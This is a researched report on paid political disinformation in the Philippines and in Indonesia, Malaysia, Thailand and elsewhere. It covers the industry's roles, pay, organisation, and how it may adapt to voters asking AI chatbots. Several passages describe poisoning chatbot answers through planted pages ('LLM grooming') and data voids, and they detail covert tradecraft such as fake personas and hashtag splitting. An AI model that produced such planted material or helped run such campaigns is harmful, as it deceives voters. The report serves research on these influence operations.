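# How paid political disinformation adapts when voters ask AI chatbots

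## What paid disinformation and AI intermediaries are

Paid political disinformation is covert campaigning in which politicians hire advertising firms, online personalities and people who run fake accounts to sway opinion in their favor, while the public takes the result for ordinary talk. It has been a business in the Philippines since at least the 2016 presidential election, and it developed around social media feeds. Some voters now ask ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots about candidates. A chatbot that stands between a voter and the original sources is an AI intermediary, as is the AI summary that a search engine places above its links.

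A Filipino on Facebook or Twitter in 2016 might have followed a "quote account", a page that posts cheerful sayings. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, Ong and Cabañes (2018) interviewed a digital marketer who ran one, whom they call Georgina. Clients hired her to promote phone companies, then celebrities and their films, then politicians. Her political posts appeared among the sayings, and followers were not told that the posts were paid for or who ran the page. She told the researchers that clients sometimes wanted explicit branding or hashtags, but that a page loses followers once they decide its owner is a paid stooge. Ong and Cabañes do not date her first political job, though they found their interviewees through people who had worked on the May 2016 campaign.

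On 12 May 2025, Filipinos voted for twelve senators from a ballot of 66 candidates, according to the EU Election Observation Mission. *How GenAI Influenced The 2025 Philippine Election* (Samonte, 2025) describes voters who used ChatGPT to narrow the field, to fill all twelve places, or to work out how best to keep a front-runner out. Some got names they had not considered, often from grassroots or activist movements. Others noticed that ChatGPT had left out people they thought were qualified, and added them back themselves. The piece is an opinion article with no sample size, so it shows that some voters did this but not how many.

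Probably few Filipino voters ask chatbots whom to vote for. Pulse Asia, a polling firm, found that voters in 2025 relied mostly on television to pick candidates, according to the Inquirer's *Survey: Filipinos mostly relied on TV in picking candidates last polls*. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, reports from an online survey of 2,021 adults that 9 per cent of Filipinos use chatbots for news each week, the same as a year earlier. Only 15 per cent trusted the answers. The 9 per cent is a rough guide at best, because people who ask chatbots for news may not ask them whom to vote for. But Pulse Asia also found that 62 per cent of respondents settled on their senators a week before the election or later, 11 per cent of them on the day itself, and people choosing twelve senators that late might want a quick list from a chatbot.

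NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) covered American voters who also asked chatbots for help deciding how to vote before that year's midterms. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested Gemini as a voting adviser on the stated preferences of 6,022 Germans.

### Why "influence operation" and not just "disinformation"

Ong and Cabañes define disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm, a definition they take from the media scholars Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. If the person sharing it believes it, it is called misinformation. The definition of disinformation fits forged documents and invented quotations, but it is a poor fit for much of what Philippine campaigns pay for.

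The strategists whom Ong and Cabañes interviewed said they never peddled outright lies, only "fudged half-truths". This claim is self-serving, but the 2022 presidential race gave it some support. Imee Marcos, a senator and the sister of the eventual winner, published a series of comic skits in which she and her influencer friends attacked a character named Len-Len, an obvious stand-in for the rival candidate, Leni Robredo. Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026), in *Chasing the Wind?*, point out that the skits did not necessarily lie. They alluded to stories about Robredo that operators had been seeding since 2016, and the audience filled in the rest. Such a skit contains no claim for fact-checkers to correct and does not break platform rules against false content.

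For this reason, Ong, Fallorina and colleagues (2022) proposed the wider term "influence operations" for the Philippine case in *Parallel Public Spheres*. Lanuza and colleagues adopt the term, defining it as "strategic communications that aim to hack attention, mobilize audiences, and influence electoral outcomes". They also prefer it because definitions of disinformation focus on content and leave out the lucrative industry that produces it in the Philippines.

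The wider term, "influence operation", has two drawbacks. It comes from the study of propaganda and military information warfare, so it suggests foreign states more than a boutique agency in Manila. Read literally, it also covers nearly everything a campaign does, since every rally seeks attention and votes. The definition therefore needs to include concealment, as *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025) does when it describes an enterprise that runs "manipulative and inauthentic activities" for political advantage. An influence operation is a planned and partly hidden effort to capture attention and sway opinion or votes, whether or not its content is false. An advertisement on a candidate's own page doesn't meet that definition, but the same advertisement on a page posing as a news outlet does. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism found more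 than a hundred political advertising pages posing as news outlets on Facebook in 2025, according to *Philippines Votes 2025*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Disinformation-for-hire means influence operations sold as a service to political or other clients. The name is a little misleading, because the content need not be false. The term covers a firm paid to run fifty fake accounts that repeat true, flattering things about a mayor, but not a volunteer who spreads disinformation by inventing a story about a politician she hates.

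An account operator is a worker who runs fake or anonymous accounts for pay. Micro-influencers are online personalities with modest followings, and nano-influencers have very small ones. According to Lanuza and colleagues, campaigns turned to them in 2019, after civil society groups pressed platforms and officials to act against the biggest partisan accounts. Smaller accounts look ordinary and are harder to trace. The journalist Regine Cabato explains two standard techniques in the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* (2025). Astroturfing makes an organised message look like spontaneous public support. Copypasta is the same text posted under many names. After the 2025 election, for example, copied posts credited Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022, with a popular law on free college tuition whose author was Senator Bam Aquino.

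### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot who wrote that tuition law. The reply comes out of roughly five steps.

1. **Training.** Months before the question, the developer runs a learning program over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. Facts that recur in the text leave a trace in the model. Events after the text was collected leave none. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, and habits such as refusing to endorse a candidate come largely from this stage.

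2. **The question.** Wording matters a good deal. "Who wrote the law?" calls for a name, while "Why does Duterte deserve credit for the law?" calls for a case in his favour. Samonte noticed the effect in 2025: users who asked for support for a candidate they had already picked tended to get it.

3. **Retrieval.** For recent or factual matters the system usually turns the question into search queries and fetches pages. It may skip this step, and then the answer rests on training alone.

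4. **Choice of sources.** A search turns up far more than the model can use. Search rankings, the company's filters and preferences among publishers, and the fit between a passage and the question cut the pile down to a handful. Outsiders can see little of this. Samonte's main complaint about ChatGPT is that its political advice rests on criteria that OpenAI does not disclose.

5. **Synthesis.** The model writes the reply piece by piece, drawing on the chosen passages and on its training, and often adds links. Disagreement between sources can disappear here, and a partisan's phrase can turn up in the same level tone as a line from the official record.

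An outsider can try to change a chatbot's reply in two main ways. One, which researchers call LLM grooming, is to publish so much material that models absorb or cite it. The other is to fill a data void, a question on which little reliable material exists. The tuition law is a poor target because there is ample public record of who wrote it. A first-time candidate for a provincial board would be a much better one.

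A feed shows posts without the user asking a question. Facebook and TikTok rank posts by what each user is likely to watch or react to, and show each one with its author, likes and comments. Account operators fake these likes and comments to create what Ong and Cabañes call "illusions of engagement". A search page lists links with their publishers' names, and the user chooses which to read. Platforms sometimes add information of their own. YouTube put an information panel above the results when someone searched for a 2025 Senate candidate, according to PhilSTAR Tech's *How Google and YouTube are helping Filipinos vote smarter* (2025), but it still listed the videos underneath.

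An AI intermediary gives the voter a single text. Unless she follows the links, she does not learn how many pages it drew on, who owned them or how many people had liked them. This makes fake likes less useful to paid disinformers, because likes affect a chatbot's answer only if they raise a page high enough for retrieval to pick it up. But it also helps them, because a slanted page that gets through loses the signs that might have put a reader on guard, such as an unfamiliar name at the top or angry comments at the bottom. If the page slants its material through hints and selection, as the Len-Len skits do, a filter for false claims will not catch it.

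### The Philippine setting

The Philippine Senate has 24 members, and the whole country elects half of them every three years. Each voter may choose up to twelve names from one national list. In 2025 voters wasted 1.4 million ballots by marking more than twelve, according to a Commission on Elections figure reported by the fact-checking organisation VERA Files. Party labels are little help, because parties have weak ideologies and politics depends on personal loyalty and image. Voters have to judge candidates individually, often dozens of them, and might ask a chatbot to help.

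Two families dominate the national contest. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 with a campaign that relied heavily on social media. In 2022 Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., son of the late dictator, became president, and Duterte's daughter Sara became vice president. Their alliance, called the UniTeam, did not last. Early in 2025 the House of Representatives, where Marcos's allies had a supermajority, impeached Sara Duterte. In March the government arrested her father and sent him to the International Criminal Court in The Hague to face charges of crimes against humanity over his war on drugs.

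So the May 2025 vote partly decided who would try the vice president, and a conviction would have barred her from the 2028 presidential election. CSIS counted six seats for Marcos's slate, four for Duterte's and two for the liberal opposition. Cabato counted five, five and two, probably because both camps had endorsed one of the winners, Camille Villar. Arugay (2025), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, describes midterms as informal referendums on the president that can also show who will contend for the office next. Marcos cannot run again, so 2028 is an open race, and both families have experience with covert online campaigning. CSIS's *Midterm Outlooks* treated the 2025 campaign as a proxy war between them.

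Most of that war took place on social media. Chua reports that 70 per cent of Filipinos got news from social media or video networks in a given week in 2026, against 42 per cent for television. Two-thirds watched news video on Facebook and 36 per cent on TikTok. Two-thirds also got news from online creators, who range from working journalists to comedians, so hired influencers can still reach a large audience.

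### Three ways the trade could change

The people who sell influence operations could try to influence AI answers, use AI as cheap labour, or lose work to it. All three can happen at once in the same firm, with different workers affected in different ways.

Targeting AI answers would mean selling clients more favorable replies from ChatGPT or Gemini, mainly by publishing planted material, which is pages written for AI systems to pick up. Some of the skills already exist. Before her quote account took off, Georgina worked for an agency that raised its clients' Google rankings, partly with fake headlines and fake websites, and she talked about it without embarrassment. Demand is much less clear while roughly one Filipino in eleven uses a chatbot for news. The evidence that would settle the question is a firm's price list, a contract, or a cluster of pages about a Philippine candidate that make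 sense only if they were written for a search program.

Operators who use AI as labour have it write comments, vary copied text and make pictures, which they still post to social media feeds. In 2016 and 2017 strategists dismissed automation. One told Ong and Cabañes that bots were "stupid and obvious and easily killed", and that only writers with an ear for popular speech could rouse a crowd. Language models have weakened that objection considerably. According to Cabato, OpenAI disclosed in June 2025 that a public relations company, Comm&Sense Inc., had used ChatGPT to generate comments and promotional material for a pro-Marcos campaign on Facebook and TikTok. It is unclear how widespread this use of AI is.

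Paid disinformation workers could lose their jobs in two ways. If voters leave social media feeds for chatbots, fake likes and comments lose their audience, and the people who produce them lose their market. Judging by the Philippine figures, that is a long way off. But managers could also cut jobs even if every voter stays on Facebook. If one person with a chatbot can do the posting of ten account operators, a manager has a reason to stop paying nine of them.

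## How the Philippine disinformation industry is organised and paid

In the Philippines, managers often pay nothing extra to the people who run their fake accounts, and in those cases replacing them with a chatbot saves no money. Of the twenty people Ong and Cabañes interviewed for *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, nine ran fake accounts, the lowest-level job in the trade. Most of the nine were junior staff in politicians' offices whose bosses had added the posting to their ordinary duties without extra pay.

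The two researchers did their fieldwork from December 2016 to December 2017. They found a domestic disinformation business that advertising people ran for local politicians. They found no evidence of the digital sweatshops they had set out to find, where low-paid Filipinos posted political material, possibly for foreign clients. The advertising people talked to them first, then introduced them to lower-level workers. The researchers also observed more than twenty Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts, and some interviewees shared the passwords to their fake accounts.

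This access let them check what people said against what they posted. Ong and Cabañes (2019), in *When Disinformation Studies Meets Production Studies*, describe Aisa, a strategist who said her firm never used fake news for a mayoral candidate, only "supplemental accounts". These turned out to be Facebook pages that posed as independent local news and slipped in memes for her client.

The researchers' account is clearer about the people at the top of the trade than those at the bottom. Managers chose which subordinates the researchers met, and the researchers had not yet interviewed the freelancers and office workers who are paid to post.

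### Strategists, influencers and account operators

Advertising and public relations strategists run the campaigns. The six in the study were mostly account or creative directors at "boutique" agencies, small local firms that take political work more readily than the multinationals, many of which forbid it. A strategist manages the budget, writes the communications plan, hires everyone else and reports to the politician. Dom, a creative director who had handled presidential candidates, earned more from advising politicians than from any of her other sidelines. The study gives no fee for her or any other strategist.

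Strategists liked to compare their work to television plots. Dom likened herself to Olivia Pope, the fixer in the American drama *Scandal*, and Grace likened herself to Olenna Tyrell of *Game of Thrones*, who secretly arranges a king's murder. Rachel, who was 28, was more earnest and saw online work as a way around a corrupt press. She wanted her firm to stop paying journalists to plant or delete stories.

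The five anonymous influencers ran joke pages, quote pages and character accounts with between 50,000 and two million followers. They had day jobs as programmers, search specialists or marketing staff. Strategists paid the most to whoever drew the most likes and retweets on a project, and the best performer might also get the latest iPhone or a meeting with a celebrity. The influencers said political work was no different from what they did for commercial brands. Some gave jobs for politicians they disliked to a colleague who was a fan. Georgina, who assembled teams of influencers, found that real fans also posted more, writing 30 to 50 posts a day compared with about five from the others.

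Colleagues helped each other find clients, but influencers also hacked and stole rival accounts because a large following brings a higher fee. Strategists changed the pay schemes and teams every year and kept their contacts to themselves so that their subordinates could not easily replace them.

Account operators follow a script and a schedule, posting a set number of messages or comments a day in community groups, on news sites and on rivals' pages. Many of the messages are plain greetings, because a busy group encourages real supporters to speak up. Others praise the politician, or pick quarrels with a rival's supporters and mock their grammar. Operators who are exposed as fakes usually go quiet. Freelancers collect a day's pay once they meet their quota, and some operators work in call-centre-style offices in politicians' home provinces. The study doesn't give pay rates for either group.

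Money was the usual motive, but some operators couldn't refuse. Risa, a recent graduate, worked for a candidate for mayor of a large city in Metro Manila. Her chief of staff ran two fake accounts and expected junior staff to do the same. Going along showed *pakikisama* (getting on with others) and *utang na loob* (repaying a debt of gratitude). Risa's account gained 20 friends, while colleagues who used revealing profile pictures gained 500 each, and the researchers suspect she sabotaged hers.

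Nobody at any level described themselves as a troll. They said the real fake news came from others in the trade or from genuine supporters who had got carried away.

### Four ways to organise the work

Ong and Cabañes (2019), in *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory*, divide the industry into four work models based on who gives the orders and where the money comes from. Campaigns often combine these models.

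Risa's case is an example of the in-house staff model, in which a politician's chief of staff makes office staff run fake accounts. If the politician already holds office, public funds cover most of the cost. This was the most common arrangement the researchers saw. Nobody sells the service, so it isn't disinformation-for-hire, and estimates of the commercial market will miss it.

Under the advertising and PR model, a politician or a private donor hires an outside strategist, who assembles influencers and operators for one project. The strategist may serve opposing camps at the same time, or change sides midway.

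The clickbait model relies on advertising income. Its best-known example is Twinmark Media Enterprises. Facebook had shut down the company's 220 Facebook pages, 73 Facebook accounts and 29 Instagram accounts by the start of the 2019 campaign. Twinmark began with celebrity gossip. Around the 2016 election, its staff noticed that stories favouring Duterte drew far more clicks than stories about his rivals, so they wrote more of them, and the company paid celebrities and influencers to repost the headlines. It pitched its services to politicians only after Duterte had won. Its advertising income may have reached 400 million pesos over four years. Writers, mostly new graduates, earned about 13,000 pesos a month. Researchers and page managers earned less, but the published figure for their pay is faulty. It equates 106 euros with 600 pesos, but at the exchange rate used for the writers' pay, 106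 euros would be about 6,000 pesos.

In the state-sponsored model, the government's communications chief is in charge, and public money pays for efforts to promote policy and intimidate critics. Ong and Cabañes rely on investigations by the news site Rappler and by VERA Files for this model, which they did not observe themselves.

When the report came out, Ong described the typical Philippine troll as a "savvy entrepreneur", according to *Philippines' 'fake news' farms thrive due to politicians, industry players* (2019). That description fits Dom, Georgina and the owners of Twinmark, but not Risa, whose arrangement was the most common.

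Politicians also hire specialists from outside these teams, such as hackers, data analysts, journalists who sell coverage, and search engine optimisers. Optimisers push flattering pages up Google's results and damaging ones down, for example by paying the owners of popular websites to link to a politician's page, since Google counts links in a page's favour. Politicians rarely declare this spending.

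### From client brief to posted comment

The researchers disguised the campaigns they heard about, so readers can't trace a real one from start to finish. But the interviews fit together well enough to construct a hypothetical example. Suppose a governor wants a Senate seat and needs voters to forget a scandal over typhoon relief.

A strategist first has to win the client. Grace told a prospective client to go online at six in the evening, and she got the job after he watched her influencers push a hashtag into Twitter's worldwide trending list. The governor's budget lists the people who will run the fake accounts as "digital support workers".

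The strategist then writes the plan, which sets out the objective, the core message, the platforms and the timetable. The governor may hardly read it. Rachel once drafted the objectives for a veteran politician's presidential campaign, and he left all of it to her, whereas she said corporate clients quibbled over everything.

The strategist then briefs a trusted influencer, who recruits about ten more and matches each account to a task. A bad-tempered character account suits an attack on the governor's rival, and a page of inspirational quotes suits a story about his kindness. The strategist also creates fake people, each with a "brand bible" that sets out the character's background, habits and opinions. Several workers may run one character in shifts, which makes it hard to keep the character consistent. Dom invented a classy, well-educated woman in a bikini, but a less careful operator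 captioned a beach photo "I'm so relax", and the bad grammar didn't fit her character.

At the agreed hour the influencers post the governor's hashtag, each in their own style. If the rival has a hashtag, they may also spread near-copies of it, with a number in place of a letter, to split his supporters between versions so that none trends. Account operators then like, share and comment on the posts. In a Facebook group for the governor's home town, an operator who said good morning to everyone at eight now writes that the governor was the only official who came after the storm. If real neighbours agree with her, they help the campaign without being paid. She may have a few dozen more comments to write to meet her quota.

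Operators are judged by the number of comments, influencers by likes and retweets, and strategists by whether the topic trends and, if possible, whether newspapers cover the trend. Nobody interviewed measured the work in votes. The governor sees the hashtag and the news story. According to Ong and Cabañes, politicians did not approve individual posts or read reports afterwards, and many preferred not to know the details.

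This arrangement protects the client, but it also lets the work stray from the strategist's plan. One influencer promoted a politician with photographs of shirtless actors, to the despair of the strategist who was trying to give the politician a squeaky-clean image. Another team's racist meme about a rival's dark skin went viral, and their strategist complained that they had gone too far. The researchers thought she was mainly worried about creating sympathy for the rival.

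Grace's demonstration also suggests that someone selling influence over AI answers would need to show the client a visible result. A politician who never reads the plan will still pay for a result he can see on his own phone, and a changed reply from ChatGPT would persuade him as well as a trending hashtag.

### What campaigns paid in 2022

Prices are much harder to find than descriptions of the work. The best source is *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (2023), a study by Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues for the media-development organisation Internews. They interviewed 21 people between July 2022 and March 2023, eleven of them influencers and the rest campaign staff, consultants and one self-described troll. Only 16 per cent of the people they approached agreed to take part. Some withdrew after reading the consent form, and others sent hostile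 emails.

Interviewees described a market with no standard rates and usually no written contracts. One deal was made inside a Ferris wheel at a shopping mall. Neither side thought a contract was necessary, because a campaign can see whether an influencer has posted, and exposure would ruin both of them. Campaigns tried out influencers with small followings on one piece of content and kept those whose posts drew a response. They paid big names a monthly retainer. Influencers willing to be vicious or to change sides could charge more.

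| What the campaign buys | Price in pesos | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Forty short videos or similar posts a month from an anonymous content team | 20,000 a month | The team's leader |
| One TikTok post, such as a song, dance or comedy sketch | 5,000 to 30,000 | A political consultant |
| Neutral content from one influencer | 25,000 at the start of the election period, rising to 250,000 in the last two months | The influencer, who refused every offer |
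| A very well-known influencer who switches from attack to praise | 500,000 a month, plus luxury vehicles | An interviewee who made the deal |
| One short video from a star | 3 million | A consultant, who thought it worth the money |

Each of these figures is one person's recollection, not a standard rate. The study gives no separate rate for micro- and nano-influencers, although the consultant's range for a TikTok post probably comes closest. The figures also leave out what influencers earn from the platforms. One influencer said that 100,000 views brought in at least 100 dollars, so both the client and the platform could pay an influencer for the same political video.

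At these rates, a candidate for mayor who hired one content team for three months and ten TikTok influencers to post twice each would spend roughly 160,000 to 660,000 pesos. The team would cost 60,000 pesos and deliver 120 videos, and the twenty influencer posts would cost between 100,000 and 600,000. Hiring a very well-known influencer for one month would add 500,000. These figures exclude the strategist's fee, the account operators' wages and the cost of boosting posts, for which the study gives no prices.

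On these figures, a team video costs 500 pesos and an influencer's post costs ten to sixty times as much, because the candidate is paying for the influencer's audience. AI video tools could then save the candidate at most 60,000 pesos. But it is unclear from the study whether the 20,000 pesos paid the whole team or only its leader. If five people were each paid that much, the videos would cost 300,000 pesos, possibly more than the influencers' posts, and the candidate would have much more reason to try AI.

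### The total for 2022

Gaw and colleagues also estimated what the presidential and vice-presidential campaigns spent on covert influencers between October 2021 and May 2022. They scored accounts on eighteen indicators covering their networks, behaviour and content, and kept those that stood out on several. This left 1,425 accounts: 587 on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 87 on Twitter. A PR firm supplied the rates that more than 300 influencers had charged commercial brands. The researchers used these to work out how price rises with followers, then applied the rates for TikTok, the cheapest platform, to posts on all four.

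Multiplying posts by prices gave about 1.5 billion pesos, or 27 million US dollars. Facebook accounted for 939 million pesos of this, an average of roughly 4.5 million per account. The sum is large because the average Facebook account made 252 posts and the method counts each one at full price. A campaign that wanted 252 posts from one person would surely negotiate a single fee.

The researchers therefore ran the calculation again with a flat retainer for the most expensive quarter of accounts. They set it at the 75th percentile, which is the bill of the cheapest account in that quarter. The total fell to about 600 million pesos, and Facebook's share of the bill fell by two-thirds. They had no data on actual retainer fees, and they call the lower figure a what-if exercise.

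The published range of 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos shows how much the estimate changes with one assumption about payment. It is not a margin of error, and the true figure could lie outside it. Some of the 1,425 accounts probably belonged to volunteers or to vloggers seeking clicks, which would make both totals too high. But commercial rates don't include the premium for changing sides or attacking in public, and the estimate excludes strategists, account operators, content teams and every other race on the ballot. The average modelled price of a post, between 10,000 and 16,000 pesos depending on the platform, does fall within the range the consultant quoted for TikTok.

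### Buyers in several camps

Gaw and colleagues divided the lower total among the presidential candidates the accounts openly supported. Marcos accounted for 351 million pesos, Robredo for 135 million, the Manila mayor Isko Moreno for 42 million and the boxer and senator Manny Pacquiao for 1 million. They could not assign the rest, partly because some YouTubers hid their preference. They rightly warn against taking the numbers literally, since an account may support a candidate without being paid, and many of their interviewees said they had volunteered. The gap between Marcos and Robredo is more believable than either sum, though it may reflect enthusiasm as well as money.

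The interviews are stronger evidence that the trade has more than one kind of client. The strategists in the 2018 study worked for politicians across the spectrum. Ong and Cabañes report that both administration and opposition candidates mobilised click armies in the 2019 midterms, and they object to accounts that treat the whole business as Duterte's invention. Gaw and colleagues interviewed a strategist who learned from a paid informant that a major influencer was angry with a politician over late payments. The strategist made a generous offer, and the influencer changed sides. He also stopped attacking another of the strategist's clients.

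Besides politicians, buyers included civil society organisations, which paid influencers to popularise fact-checks and asked them to keep the arrangement quiet. The content may have been accurate, but the arrangement was concealed, as in any other covert campaign.

### How the trade changed from 2016 to 2025

In 2016, campaigns relied on people with huge followings. Mocha Uson, a performer with millions of Facebook followers, campaigned for Duterte and later held several government posts, while the writer of Pinoy Ako Blog supported his rival Mar Roxas. By 2019, campaigns were hiring micro-influencers (10,000 to 50,000 followers) and nano-influencers (1,000 to 9,999). Many hid their faces and names, and some of their work moved into closed Facebook groups.

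The shift to small accounts followed the pressure on big partisan accounts that Lanuza and colleagues describe, but marketing probably played a part too. Campaigns believed that small accounts had a closer bond with their followers, which would have been a reason to hire them even without scrutiny of the big ones. Campaigns still used stars, as the 3 million pesos for one video in 2022 shows.

In 2022, the content of disinformation changed more than the size of the accounts spreading it. Operators turned to material that relied on allusion, such as the Len-Len skits, and TikTok suited it. Users could layer clips, screenshots and captions to look like proof, and the platform showed the result to people who had never followed a political account. But many campaigns managed their influencers poorly. Staff told Gaw and colleagues that they gave influencers vague lines and let them do as they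 liked. Only Marcos's campaign, with its slogan of unity, kept to a uniform message.

By 2025 some of the organising had moved out of Manila. Lanuza and colleagues did fieldwork from October 2024 to March 2025 in Laoag, a city of about 110,000 people in the Marcos family's home province, and in Cebu City in the central Philippines. In Laoag, local vloggers had formed collectives that did much of an agency's job, handling sponsorships and campaign partnerships, sharing out the work and helping to set prices. Members were paid in cash or in Facebook Stars, which viewers buy and creators exchange for money. A shared Ilocano identity and loyalty to the Marcoses made formal contracts unnecessary. The same person might be a civic volunteer, a lifestyle vlogger and a campaign endorser, so followers would have trouble telling in which role they were speaking.

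A collective like this works without an outside strategist, so it leaves much less of a paper trail. Its members also know what local people already think. When the president and his sister Imee quarrelled in public, people in Laoag tended to call it *away pamilya*, a family feud, and Imee Marcos still came first in the city's vote for senators. Campaign material from the national Marcos–Duterte fight could not simply be reused there.

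In Cebu City, the researchers found politicians using the city's publicly funded information pages as news outlets, even though the city has three daily newspapers and more than twenty radio stations, which should make it harder to capture. The pages published faster than the local press, and short-staffed newsrooms copied from them. One page, set up in 2012, had more than 300,000 followers, and former and current city leaders fought over who owned it. This is closer to the in-house model than to a service for sale. Such pages may also matter more for chatbots than the vloggers do, because they publish written local news every day, which a search program can quote if it can read them.

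The Cebu work also gives a reason to doubt how much paid disinformation achieves. People offline talked about flooding, traffic and food prices, while other subjects often dominated local Facebook groups. Voters in the hill villages relied more on the word of a village chief than on any campaign. The incumbents lost in 2025 despite several advantages of office, including the pages.

Lanuza and colleagues studied two cities, which cannot represent the whole country. They chose the cities to make a case for a research method, so they give no prices and no count of collectives. They also saw campaigns beginning to use generative AI, for purposes ranging from cartoon greetings to coordinated attacks.

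### The opacity double bind

Few of these numbers are firm because campaign finance is hidden and platform data is closed, a combination Lanuza and colleagues call the "opacity double bind". Either problem alone would make research harder, but together they stop researchers from using what is visible on one side to work out what is missing on the other.

Politicians pay in cash through intermediaries and often don't deal with the workers at all. The leader of the content team in 2022 knew his creatives and the middleman but never learned who financed them. Candidates must report their spending to the Commission on Elections, but the reports tend to understate it and leave out most influencer work. Even the official papers that Gaw and colleagues obtained had relevant details blacked out.

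Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook. Meta's Ad Library, a public record of advertisements, should show who pays to boost political posts. It showed very little in Laoag because campaigns boosted their material through personal and entertainment pages that nobody had registered as political. The researchers had to ask local media workers what online promotion cost.

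A researcher with a candidate's actual financial records could match payments to posts, and one with full platform data could find the pages that boosted the same material and ask who ran them. Researchers with neither must infer payment from behaviour, as Gaw and colleagues did with eighteen indicators. Accounts that post constantly and copy each other stand out under this method, but some paid accounts don't, such as a nano-influencer who mentions a candidate twice among cooking posts, or a vlogger whose neighbours know he is paid but whose page looks like everyone else's.

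Researchers are therefore more likely to miss careful operators than careless ones, which complicates the history from 2016 to 2025. If campaigns keep moving towards smaller accounts and informal payment, researchers will find fewer of them even when spending grows. The switch to small accounts could also look sudden only because researchers started looking for them in 2019. The figure of 3 million pesos for one video came to light only because a consultant agreed to talk, so the lack of a known price for a favourable AI answer in the Philippines is weak evidence that nobody sells one.

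## Paid influence work in other countries and for foreign clients

Indonesians call an account operator a "buzzer". Researchers know what some buzzers earn, but not yet what most account operators in the Philippines earn. *Organisation and funding of social media propaganda*, by Wijayanto and Berenschot, draws on 78 interviews with buzzers, the coordinators who recruit them and others in the trade.

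A buzzer usually runs between ten and 300 anonymous Twitter accounts. He needs many phone numbers to register them, and the researchers saw piles of phone cards at some interviews. He posts from a lead account, the "general", then retweets from "soldier" accounts, partly with scheduling software, until the hashtag trends. Clients generally pay per account. One buzzer got 50,000 to 100,000 rupiah for each of his 35 accounts, or two to three million rupiah a month (190 to 280 Australian dollars). A coordinator got 200,000 rupiah for each of the 65 accounts he managed, or 13 million a month. It is unclear whether he paid his buzzers out of that. If he did, he would save money by running the accounts himself with a chatbot, unlike a Philippine chief of staff whose juniors post for free.

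### Who pays Indonesia's buzzers

In 2019 the Indonesian government wanted to curb the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK), and students protested. Within days a hashtag linking the KPK to the Taliban was trending on Twitter, and newspapers wrote about it. Wijayanto and Berenschot found no evidence that KPK staff had embraced extremism. They describe the campaign as orchestrated, and trace the money behind such work to officials, politicians and businesspeople who want licences or contracts. During the pandemic some officials paid buzzers from "socialisation funds", public money for explaining policy. A politician hoping for a cabinet post paid one buzzer three million rupiah a month to retweet him and comment on his posts.

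The evidence about what buzzers earned is better than the evidence about who hired them. Buzzers told the researchers their own pay, but they often identified the client only as someone close to a minister, and Wijayanto and Berenschot concede that talk about funding is mostly gossip.

The teams form for one campaign and then break up, much like the "success teams" that run Indonesian candidates' election campaigns. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, found that student and civic organisations help coordinators recruit, because members already trust each other and meet party people and consultants there. Buzzers don't have to support the candidates they promote. A former journalist who has worked as one since the 2014 elections told ABC (2024), the Australian broadcaster, that "it's pure business" and that he would work for candidates he disliked. He also thought the trade had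 become much more professional. Some agency owners now present themselves as digital marketers, according to CSIS's *Democracy in the Digital Age*, so the contrast with Manila's advertising firms may be fading.

Indonesian prosecutors have given the most detailed account of a single job. In May 2025 the Attorney General's Office arrested a buzzer, M. Adhiya Muzakki, for allegedly running a campaign against its corruption investigations. According to The Jakarta Post's *Social media ‘buzzer’ arrested for obstructing AGO corruption probe* (2025), the office alleges that a lawyer gave him 860 million rupiah, about 52,000 US dollars, and that he paid 150 people 1.5 million rupiah each. Those payments would total 225 million rupiah, about a quarter of the money. Because the office was also the campaign's alleged target, its figures need more caution than a buzzer's account of his own pay.

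### Malaysia's cybertroopers and Thailand's soldiers

Malaysians use "cybertrooper" for someone who argues online on behalf of a party. The word spread after the 2008 general election, when the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the dominant party since independence, lost ground to an opposition that was stronger online. UMNO then built teams of bloggers and commenters, and its rivals have been accused of doing the same. Public money probably paid for some of the work. Critics regarded one government communications department as UMNO's propaganda arm, and the coalition that defeated the party in 2018 closed it. Pay and contracts are much less well documented than in Indonesia. The strongest evidence about a Malaysian operation dates from 2022, when Meta removed 596 Facebook accounts and 180 pages and linked the network to the Royal Malaysia Police, though outsiders cannot check the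 internal data behind that link.

In Thailand the evidence points to the armed forces, with soldiers doing the work under orders rather than under contract. In a parliamentary debate in 2020, an opposition politician produced what he said were internal papers on the military's online operations. That October Twitter took down 926 accounts that it linked to the Royal Thai Army, which denied running them. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that most of the accounts had few or no followers. A few months later Facebook removed 185 accounts, pages and groups that it linked to the military's Internal Security Operations Command. That network targeted the southern provinces, where the army is fighting an insurgency.

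A private contractor with so few followers would struggle to win another job, but a military unit can carry on for years because its commanders control the budget and may be satisfied as long as the soldiers post.

### Firms that sell to anyone

In 2022 three reporters from Radio France, *Haaretz* and *TheMarker* posed as agents for a client who wanted to delay an election in Africa. They secretly filmed Tal Hanan, an Israeli who called himself Jorge. He offered to interfere in an election for between six and fifteen million euros, and showed them software that controlled some 30,000 fake profiles. To test it, the reporters asked him to spread a rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on social media, had died, and a hashtag about the death spread widely. Hanan also said that his team had worked on 33 presidential campaigns and won 27 of them. He was trying to sell his services, so the emu test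 is better evidence of what he could do than the victories he claimed. He denied any wrongdoing when the story came out in 2023.

Companies and lobbies may also be clients. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a network that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia and attacked export controls in November 2026. Model Republic traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. If the tracing is right, either the operation is still running or someone else now controls its accounts.

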